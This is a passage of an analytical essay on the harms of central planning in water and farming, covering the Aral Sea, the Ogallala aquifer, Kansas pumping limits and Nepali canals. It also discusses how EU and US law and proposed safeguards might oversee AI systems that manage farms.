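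The planners compared only tangible economic benefits, such as fishing, and largely dismissed environmental harm. They expected a hard crust of salt to form on the exposed seabed and keep the most damaging salts in place. The crust did not form, and storms carried an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land. A few scientists had warned of serious consequences, but even they underestimated them. The planners therefore left environmental protection out of their goal and also wrongly predicted what would happen to the salt.

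The early evidence was also reassuring, because the flow into the sea had not measurably fallen by 1960, even though irrigation already consumed about 40 cubic kilometres of river water a year. Less water reached the deltas, so less flooded the plains and evaporated there, which offset what the farms took. This offset reached its limit in the 1960s, just as irrigation expanded further.

| | 1960 | 1987 |
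|---|---|---|
| Irrigated land in the basin | 5 million ha | 7.6 million ha |
| Surface level of the sea | 53.4 m | 40.5 m |
| Area | 68,000 km² | 41,000 km² |
| Volume | 1,090 km³ | 374 km³ |
| Salt per litre | 10 g | 27 g |

By the early 1980s, 20 of the 24 native fish species had disappeared and the commercial catch had fallen to zero. The fishery had reportedly supported 60,000 jobs. The smaller sea also moderated the climate less, which shortened the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta by about ten days and forced cotton plantations there to switch to rice.

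In 1975 a Soviet commission forecast that the Aral Sea would stand at 46.3 metres in 1990. It assumed irrigation improvements that nobody carried out, and the actual level was 38 metres, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*. The Dutch nitrogen programme later rested on the same kind of mistaken assumption. When irrigation in the Aral basin did become more efficient in the 1980s, farms withdrew about a quarter less water per hectare, but Micklin thought total consumption had probably not changed, because the irrigated area had grown and less water drained back to the rivers. By then, reclamation agencies were introducing optimization models as part of the remedy.

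The Aral Sea kept shrinking after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It eventually lost about nine-tenths of its 1960 area, although a dam finished in 2005 has helped the small northern part recover. Uzbekistan kept state cotton quotas until 2020. Cotton and wheat farmers there still want the freedom to choose what to plant and where to sell it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Farmers Have No Freedom* (2026).

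### Cotton that existed only on paper

For the five-year plan that began in 1976, Soviet planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan. Meeting that target by any means became a matter of political stability for the republic's leaders, according to Cucciolla's thesis, *The crisis of Soviet power in Central Asia* (2017). Officials invented part of the reported harvest. Cucciolla's article *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (2017) reports that the Soviet state was paying for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of nonexistent cotton every year, about 5 percent of the target. Between 1976 and 1983 the fraud cost almost four billion rubles.

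Investigations and purges followed. By January 1985, 40 of Uzbekistan's 65 regional party secretaries had lost their posts, and the affair officially involved more than 20,000 people. A senior Soviet prosecutor later accused the two best-known investigators of extorting confessions, including through torture, so the number of people accused is a poor measure of how many were guilty.

Reporting cotton that was never grown made an unrealistic target look achievable, which gave planners less reason to lower it. The fraud did not itself dry out the sea, because the nonexistent cotton used no water.

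The Aral disaster is strong evidence that a central planner can do immense harm without an optimizer, but it is no evidence that an optimizer would have done better. If planners had given a linear program the six million tons of cotton as a constraint, it would have minimized the cost of growing them. That might have saved water, or it might have freed enough money to irrigate still more desert. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of central control, because the same state chose the goal, ran the farms and could ignore its critics.

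### An aquifer with no planner

The High Plains aquifer, also called the Ogallala, lies under parts of eight US states from South Dakota to Texas. Thousands of farmers pump from it, each deciding how much to use. Between about 1950 and 2019, its water level fell by an average of about 16.5 feet. It lost about 286 million acre-feet of water (350 cubic kilometres), roughly half of what the Aral Sea lost between 1960 and 1987.

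Some areas differ greatly from the average. *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) cites declines of more than 150 feet in parts of the south, and a forecast that 24 percent of the land now irrigated from the aquifer will be unable to support irrigated crops by 2100.

Farmers can overpump a shared aquifer even if none of them is careless. Suppose 100 farmers share an aquifer, and pumping one more unit of water earns a farmer $50 but adds $80 to the group's future pumping costs, or 80 cents per farmer. The farmer who pumps it gains $49.20. If all 100 do the same, each earns $50 and pays $80. A farmer who holds back alone gives up $50 and still pays for the others' pumping.

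Government had some influence on these farmers. Kansas has administered water rights since 1945, but for decades farmers pumped more water than rain replaced. Public money also subsidized the sprinkler nozzles that led them to pump more. Still, nobody set a production target for the region or told farmers what to grow.

### The limit at Sheridan 6

Sheridan 6 is an area of northwest Kansas where the water table was falling especially fast. Its irrigators proposed a limit on pumping under a 2012 state law, and the state's chief engineer approved it at the end of that year. From 2013 each farmer could pump 55 inches of water per eligible acre over five years, about 20 percent less than in the past. The limit was binding, and meters recorded water use.

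The five-year period let a farmer use more water in a dry year and less in a wet one. Farm Progress reports that farmers installed soil moisture probes, switched off sprinklers when it rained, and planted half of some circular fields with wheat or sorghum instead of corn.

| Period | Water used in Sheridan 6 (acre-feet) | Water used by neighbours (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 126,200 | 120,231 |
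| 2013–17 | 85,361 | 113,924 |
| 2018–22 | 88,674 | 110,593 |

Economists separate the effect of the limit from that of the weather by subtracting the neighbours' change in water use from the change inside the area, a method called difference-in-differences. In the first five years, water use fell by 32 percent inside Sheridan 6 and by 5 percent in the neighbouring area, a difference of 27 percentage points.

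Lambert and colleagues more carefully compared 169 wells inside the area with 199 others within three miles of it, using records from 2003 to 2023. After adjusting for rainfall, crops and lasting differences between sites, they estimated that the limit cut water use per acre by 16 percent, and they found no significant change in the irrigated area. Earlier studies, which ended in 2016 or 2017, had put the reduction at 23 to 31 percent. Part of the gap probably arises because the neighbours adopted their own limit of 76 inches over five years in 2018.

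The limit may not explain the whole drop in the table. In the first period, Sheridan 6 farmers used only about three-quarters of the 114,000 acre-feet they had allowed themselves. Some may have been saving water for a dry year. The 2008–12 baseline also includes the severe drought of 2012, when crops needed more irrigation.

The effect on profit is less certain than the effect on water. Bill Golden, a Kansas State University economist, had predicted that farmers would lose money, according to KSAL's *Water Conservation Proves Profitable*. After studying the results, he told Circle of Blue that cutting water use was "not economically detrimental" (*Kansas Farmers Dramatically and Profitably Pare Water for Irrigation*). One reason is that the last few inches of water add little grain, much like the last kilograms of nitrogen. Lambert's team, which included Golden, estimated that farmers saved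 $5.48 an acre on pumping, but this raised profit only if yields and prices held steady.

The farmers' vote is better evidence. When the first limit expired, they could have accepted a looser one of 66 inches, but they voted to keep 55. However, they had volunteered for the limit, and farmers who expected one to ruin them would presumably not have proposed it. The cut may also be too small. Estimates of the reduction needed to stabilize the aquifer in western Kansas range from 21 to about 80 percent.

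### When the state imposes the cut

At Walnut Creek, in central Kansas, by contrast, the state imposed the limit. Its chief engineer restricted pumping there in 1992 because it was reducing the flow to a wildlife area. This limit and the one at Sheridan 6 each cut groundwater use by about 20 percent, according to *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture* (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026). The state made larger cuts for holders of newer rights, while the Sheridan 6 farmers shared the cut regardless of seniority.

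The costs may have differed. Lindamood and Sampson estimate that land prices at Walnut Creek fell by about 32 percent relative to similar land after the restriction, but they had only seven sales from before it. Prices in Sheridan 6 were about 20 percent higher than those nearby, a difference they attribute to better land. The Kansas Water Office reports that crop revenue at Walnut Creek fell in the short run, with no statistically significant loss in the long run. Central control could evidently save the water, but it is unclear whether local control did so more cheaply.

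Water use can also fall because the aquifer is running low. In Wichita County, further south, groundwater use fell by 52.3 percent between 2007 and 2023 (Golden, 2025, *The Rural Economic Effects of Ogallala Aquifer Depletion*). A binding limit began only in 2021, so much of the decline may have happened because wells could no longer supply as much.

### Farmers' canals and agency canals in Nepal

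Nepal allows a more direct comparison of local and agency control, because farmers there built and run thousands of canals while a government department runs others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Wai Fung Lam and colleagues combined case studies and field visits into one database. It covered 127 irrigation systems in an early comparison and 229 in a later one, most of them run by farmers.

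Getting water to the far end is the hardest test of a canal. During the monsoon, water reached the far end in about nine in ten farmer-run systems and about half of the agency-run ones. In the dry spring, it did so in roughly one in four farmer-run systems and one in twelve agency-run ones. The farmer-run systems also produced more crops per hectare and were in better repair. Lam found that these advantages remained after adjusting for differences in physical setting.

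The farmers' canals often had cruder equipment, which may have helped. A dam of stones and brushwood washes out regularly, and farmers near the intake have to share water with those at the far end to get their help rebuilding it. A concrete dam removes the need for that help, so if an agency builds one without a new agreement on sharing, the farmers near the intake can take as much water as they like.

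The comparison still favours the farmers for reasons unrelated to management. Farmer-run canals that had been abandoned could not be studied, while a government canal can survive on public money however badly it works. Agency systems also tended to be larger, and large canals are harder to run whoever is in charge. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if they were measured.

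A later study by Lam and Ostrom avoids some of these problems by following the same 19 farmer-run systems after an aid project improved them in the 1980s. Most did better at first, but only a minority kept the gains, typically those whose farmers continued to enforce their own rules. Local control therefore doesn't guarantee good management, though the study had no agency-run canals for comparison.

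### Four explanations for the harm

Central control could do harm because its goal is narrow, but also because the people in charge don't know local conditions, because they don't hear bad news or don't respond to it, or because the people affected cannot leave.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Both the Aral planners and the High Plains farmers left out costs to others | In Nepal, farmers and officials had much the same purpose but different results |
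| Missing local knowledge | FORPLAN scheduled harvests that crews could not carry out; Sheridan 6 farmers each found their own way to save | Aral planners foresaw that the sea would shrink; High Plains farmers know their own land and wells |
| Weak feedback | Uzbek officials falsified harvests; planners ignored warnings about the Aral | Hydrologists have tracked the High Plains decline for decades, and most pumping continued |
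| Lack of exit | Uzbek farmers could not choose another crop | A High Plains farmer who stops pumping leaves more water for the neighbours to take |

The narrow goal best explains why the water disappeared. The ministry that drained a sea and the thousands of independent farmers who drained an aquifer all pursued goals that ignored how much water was left. In Kansas, a binding limit reduced pumping whether farmers or the state proposed it, and farmers could still pursue profit within it. The harm therefore did not require central control, which was part of the remedy in Walnut Creek.

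But central control can make a bad goal harder to correct. Farmers in one corner of Kansas could try a limit without persuading the whole region, and their neighbours adopted a weaker version five years later. No Uzbek district could test a lower cotton target on its own. Local knowledge also seems to matter more for carrying out a limit than for choosing it. The chief engineer did not need to know which fields to switch to wheat, because the farmers could decide that.

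A farmer who can ignore a bad crop plan has some protection from the planner, but a pumping limit fails if anyone can opt out. The limit in Sheridan 6 worked partly because nobody could opt out.

### Failures leave more records than successes

Any comparison based on documented cases probably makes central control look worse than it is. Suppose a country has 500 centrally run irrigation systems and 500 local ones, and 50 of each fail badly. Investigators write up 40 of the central failures, because they are large and a ministry is to blame, but only 5 of the local ones. Central systems then account for 40 of the 45 documented failures, even though both kinds failed at the same rate.

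Successes are even easier to miss. Nobody holds an inquiry when a reservoir releases the right amount of water or a sowing plan works. The evidence that a system works often comes from the people who built it, as with the World Food Programme's estimate of its savings. The well-documented failures can show how systems go wrong, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to list every system in use before they knew the results, then follow them all.

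## Who caught the harms, and what oversight would AI control need?

The documented failures also show who noticed the damage and what it took to stop it.

| Case | Stated objective | Harm | Who detected it | Years from launch to correction | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US freight railroads | A lower operating ratio | Mills ran out of grain for feed | Customers | At least 3 | Regulator's emergency order |
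| Dutch nitrogen programme | Room for growth while total nitrogen falls | Permits for pollution against cuts that had not happened | Environmental groups | 4 | Highest administrative court |
| First US land-retirement auctions | A set number of acres | Rents far above local rates | Congress's auditors | About 6 | New bidding rules after the audit |
| Greek pasture payments | Support for herders, paid by the hectare | Money for pasture that claimants never used | EU auditors and prosecutors | At least 9 | EU penalty and criminal charges |
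| US forest plans | Highest present net value | Timber sales in owl habitat | Biologists and environmental groups | 11 | Federal court |
| Colorado River guidelines | Predictable sharing of shortages | Reservoirs fell to a quarter of capacity | The dams' operator | 19 | Interior Department, as the old rules expired |
| China's farmland replacement | A constant area of farmland | Poor hillside replaced good paddy | Researchers and national inspectors | 20 | Central government |
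| Aral Sea irrigation | More cotton | The sea lost nine-tenths of its area | Soviet planners and scientists | About 45 for the northern part, never for the rest | A dam that Kazakhstan built with World Bank money |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Colorado River correction took 12 years if the first fix, in 2019, counts, even though it was inadequate. The railroad order only secured some corn trains for one customer, and the court that protected the owl stopped timber sales without changing the planning model.

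### Noticing a harm and stopping it

Outsiders found the harm in five of the eight cases. They were usually looking at something the operator had no reason to measure, such as owls, empty pasture or a mill's feed bins. On the Colorado River and the Aral Sea, the people in charge could see the problem in water levels they already recorded, yet these cases were among the three slowest to be corrected. Soviet planners thought the loss worthwhile, and the Colorado's users could not agree on who should take less. Better monitoring would have helped in most of the eight cases but changed little in those two.

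Expert reviewers acted first in some cases and courts in others. In the Netherlands, the national commission on environmental impact assessment criticized the model's false precision seven years before the judgment. In the United States, the first court order protecting the owl came a year before the Forest Service published its own critique. Courts mattered because they could order a halt. The Dutch government kept using the permit model even after an expert committee found it unfit for permitting in 2020. The US railroad regulator responded fastest, using its emergency powers within days.

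The designers of a faulty system rarely bore the losses when it was corrected. Law-abiding Dutch businesses lost their legal protection, Greek taxpayers paid the EU penalty, and timber counties in the Pacific Northwest lost income when the logging stopped. The American land auctions were an exception, since the landowners who lost out had been collecting inflated rents. An operator who expects others to bear the losses from a late correction has less reason to look for problems early, and this would apply to an AI company as much as to a ministry.

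### When EU law treats water control as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One entry on its list covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions:

- The system must directly protect the infrastructure against failures that could injure people or damage property.
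- It must serve drinking-water supply or waste water.
- Its operator must be an organization that a member state has designated as critical under a separate law on resilience.

A pressure sensor in a drinking-water network can qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system does not qualify if its operator has no such designation. Irrigation is not on the list, so software that opened every canal gate in a farming valley would not qualify either. Fish deaths in a dry river would not change that, because the test concerns people and property.

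The treatment of optimizers is less settled. The draft excludes tools that only improve efficiency or cut costs. Two months after it appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The regulation also excludes tools used solely for optimization, but it counts any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. The chapter on consumer and industrial products in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows how this could work. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently may qualify if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, while software that only schedules the heating does not.

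By the same reasoning, AI that minimizes chemical use at a drinking-water plant might qualify if a fault could let contaminated water through, though the draft on infrastructure seems narrower. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. The operator must assign trained people to that oversight. The July amendment delayed these duties for water systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation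 of decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, but not on those in critical infrastructure.

| Use of AI | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Detecting dangerous pressure in a designated supplier's drinking-water network | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Opening irrigation gates to match farmers' orders | Outside the entry on water |
| Recommending crops, water or fertilizer | Outside the high-risk list |
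| Scoring claims for farm subsidies | Probably outside, since the entry on public benefits concerns services such as healthcare and social security |
| Stopping a driverless farm machine when a person is in the way | Mainly a matter for machinery or vehicle law |

The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the existing machinery safety law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These could make a field robot safer for people nearby, but they do not limit how much nitrogen it spreads.

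None of the eight systems in the first table would clearly have been high-risk under the Act. Some would not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a fixed scoring formula.

### Cyberattacks and the American approach

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers medium-sized and large food wholesalers, producers and processors, but not most farms. These companies must protect their networks, keep backups and consider the security of their suppliers. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and about a month more to send a final report. An attack like the one on the meat company JBS would clearly trigger these reporting duties, but software that drained a river while working as designed would not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported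 in July that proposed changes to NIS2 were still going through the EU's legislative process.

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. *Adaptive Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture and Food Systems* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, describes US oversight as a combination of agency guidance, technical standards and rules for particular sectors. For example, an AI sprayer must comply with pesticide law, but no federal licence covers AI that manages a farm.

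Federal agencies have more specific duties when they use AI themselves. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) records that the White House budget office replaced its earlier instructions with memo M-25-21 in April 2025. For systems with a high impact on people's rights or safety, the memo requires testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, though agencies can waive some requirements. The memo could cover AI that decides who receives federal farm payments, but it would not cover a private company's irrigation software.

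Guidance on AI agents is even less developed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) found that the regulators it reviewed were still only producing research papers or running consultations. It argues that uncertainty about how such systems will act makes their risks much harder to predict, which is a problem because these laws generally rely on the company to assess those risks first.

### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

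In a 2022 risk analysis, Tzachor and colleagues described three groups of risks from farm AI. The first concerns data, since research has concentrated on crops such as wheat, rice and corn and often leaves out Indigenous farming and mixed planting. The second comes from pursuing yield at the expense of ecosystems and people who cannot afford the technology. The third comes from scale. If the same algorithms irrigate, fertilize and inspect one variety of crop over a huge area, a model error or badly calibrated sensors could damage the whole crop. Machines that respond to one another faster than people can intervene might also turn a small fault into a larger one.

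They blame past damage on a failure to anticipate technology's effects, and propose involving applied ecologists and rural anthropologists in its design. They also favour data cooperatives that farmers own and control, and early trials in "digital sandboxes", which are supervised, low-risk test sites. More recent proposals focus more on what happens after launch. *Adaptive Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture and Food Systems* calls for rules that regulators revise as results come in, because a model may behave differently in another season or region. *How to govern AI in agriculture responsibly*, an article on the OECD's AI website, recommends regular impact assessments and audits.

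The table gives a rough judgement of how each proposal would have fared in the past.

| Proposal | Where it might have helped earlier | Where it would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists in design | China, if they had won a rule on soil quality from the start | The Aral Sea, where planners dismissed scientists' warnings |
| Data cooperatives | The railroads, whose customers could have pooled records of late trains | Greece, where some farmers profited from false records |
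| Trials in sandboxes | US forests, where a trial could have exposed harvests that broke the rules on clearings | The Dutch programme, which relied on governments keeping promises |
| Independent audits | The US land auctions, where an audit did help | The Aral Sea, where the state could ignore its critics |
| Scheduled revision of rules | The Colorado River, where fixed guidelines lasted almost two decades | The railroads, whose managers could already change course whenever they liked |

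Including ecologists on a team achieves little if their managers can overrule them. The US forest teams included biologists, yet timber sales in owl habitat continued until a judge stopped them. Ecologists would have more influence if they had formal power to delay a launch, or if the operator had to publish their objections.

Sandboxes are best at catching technical faults. Two weeks of supervised testing should reveal an agent that never answers its messages, like the one in charge of the Iowa corn plot. But an aquifer may take decades to show damage, and few people try to game a system until they stand to gain real money. The EU now requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and tests there can include supervised use in real conditions. Tzachor and colleagues also suggest sharing anonymized reports of failed trials, which would help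 fill the gap in what researchers know about failure rates.

A data cooperative could catch mistakes in farming software's advice that no single farm would notice. One disappointing field proves little, but if 500 farms pooled their records, they might find that the software had recommended 20 kilograms too much nitrogen per hectare on most of them. They would be less likely to notice the effect on a river that nobody in the group monitors, and might have financial reasons not to report it. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *No one has to lose* warns that state control of farm data leads to surveillance, while community control earns trust but lacks scale.

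Federated learning, another recent suggestion, trains a shared model while each farm keeps its own data. This protects privacy, but it doesn't correct a bad objective and may make it harder for auditors to trace an error to the data that caused it.

IPES-Food (2026), an international panel of food-system experts, raises the more fundamental objection that digital farming hands farmers' decisions to distant algorithms with little accountability. In a press release circulated by Third World Network (2026), it argues that companies and governments are overlooking better, bottom-up innovations. More freedom would have helped Uzbek cotton farmers, but High Plains farmers who made their own decisions kept draining the aquifer until some of them accepted a common limit.

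### Fast systems and slow courts

All these remedies may be too slow for AI. The quickest correction in the first table took at least three years. A system that managed water and crops for a whole country could do permanent damage sooner, and a court cannot restore an extinct fish or a collapsed aquifer. The idea of such a system also appears outside fiction. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *“AI in charge” of policymaking and agrifood systems governance* describes a scenario, developed with the French research institute CIRAD, in which people delegate difficult trade-offs to AI. It was one of five possible futures in a foresight study, not a plan.

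AI adds to the danger mainly by giving many farms the same instructions at once and by removing people who might have refused a bad order. Faster decisions do not always cause faster damage. FORPLAN scheduled logging by the decade, and a river dries out at the same speed whether software or an official opens the gates. AI can also make correction easier, but only if the operator agrees that something is wrong. An operator can change a software objective in an afternoon, whereas training a railway crew takes months.

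*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to work out how much human checking is worth. It calculates the expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm.

Suppose a district's irrigation software gives a bad order on 2 percent of the 200 days in a season, and each bad order destroys $50,000 of crops if carried out. With no checks, the district can expect to lose $200,000 a season. An operator who catches nine in ten bad orders reduces the expected loss to $20,000, so the checking is worth up to $180,000 a season, or $100,000 if the operator gets bored and catches only half.

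This calculation works for small, repeated losses that a district can recover from. It is much less useful for a rare failure that destroys a wetland, because nobody knows the probability and later seasons can't make up for the loss. If one fault caused failures in a hundred districts at once, there could also be too few experienced people to deal with them.

AI control would need some oversight that acts as fast as the system it supervises. A gauge downstream, run by someone other than the irrigation company, could automatically stop the pumps whenever the river fell below a legal minimum. Legislators and courts would settle that minimum beforehand, when there is time to argue. This would miss some harms, such as the 2023 fish deaths at Menindee, but it would prevent the most predictable kind of damage without waiting for a lawsuit.

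### What the safeguards would cost

A staged rollout limits how much one mistake can destroy. Suppose 100 districts each have a wetland, and new water software earns each district $1 million a year if it works. If the software has a hidden flaw, it ruins a district's wetland in the second year of use, and nobody can detect the damage before then.

| Rollout | Wetlands lost if the software is flawed | Earnings given up if it works |
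|---|---|---|
| All 100 districts at once | 100 | $0 |
| 5 districts for one year, then the rest | 100 | $95 million |
| 5 districts for two years, then the rest | 5 | $190 million |

The one-year trial is the worst choice because it costs $95 million and finds no flaws. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, and flawed software earns nothing, the two-year trial is worthwhile when a wetland is worth more than $18 million. A real two-year trial might still miss a flaw, because two wet years could hide a problem that appears in the first drought. Regulators should therefore decide which conditions a trial has to include as well as how long it lasts.

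Independent measurement would have helped in more of the eight cases than any other safeguard, but some harms are much harder to measure than others. Inspectors can check in an afternoon whether a pasture is empty, whereas no instrument can trace nitrogen on a distant heath to a single barn. Whoever pays for the measurements should not be able to suppress them. An automatic water cut-off needs a second gauge and a person who can override it, or a faulty reading could kill a crop. But farmers will press hardest for an override during a drought, when the river most needs protection.

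Manual fallback costs money every year, mostly in wages for staff who seem idle. Running the system by hand for a few days each year would be cheaper, and would show whether there are enough staff and whether they still know how to set the gates. The safe setting also needs thought, since closing every irrigation gate protects the river but could ruin crops within days in a hot summer.

Rights of appeal are the most useful safeguard for people who did nothing wrong, such as an honest herder whose payment stops because of a faulty score. Canada's directive on automated decisions already requires federal agencies to offer recourse. But if only farmers can appeal, no one can appeal on behalf of the river. The US forest appeals process avoided this problem by letting environmental groups challenge decisions about land they did not own, but the appeals caused long delays.

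Separating urgent cases from the rest could reduce that cost. A regulator could have a few days to suspend an order that threatens irreversible damage, while ordinary disputes about money could take longer. Operators could pay into a compensation fund before they launch a system, so that farmers who relied on its decisions in good faith would not have to pay to correct them. The fund would make AI control more expensive, and small suppliers might struggle to pay.
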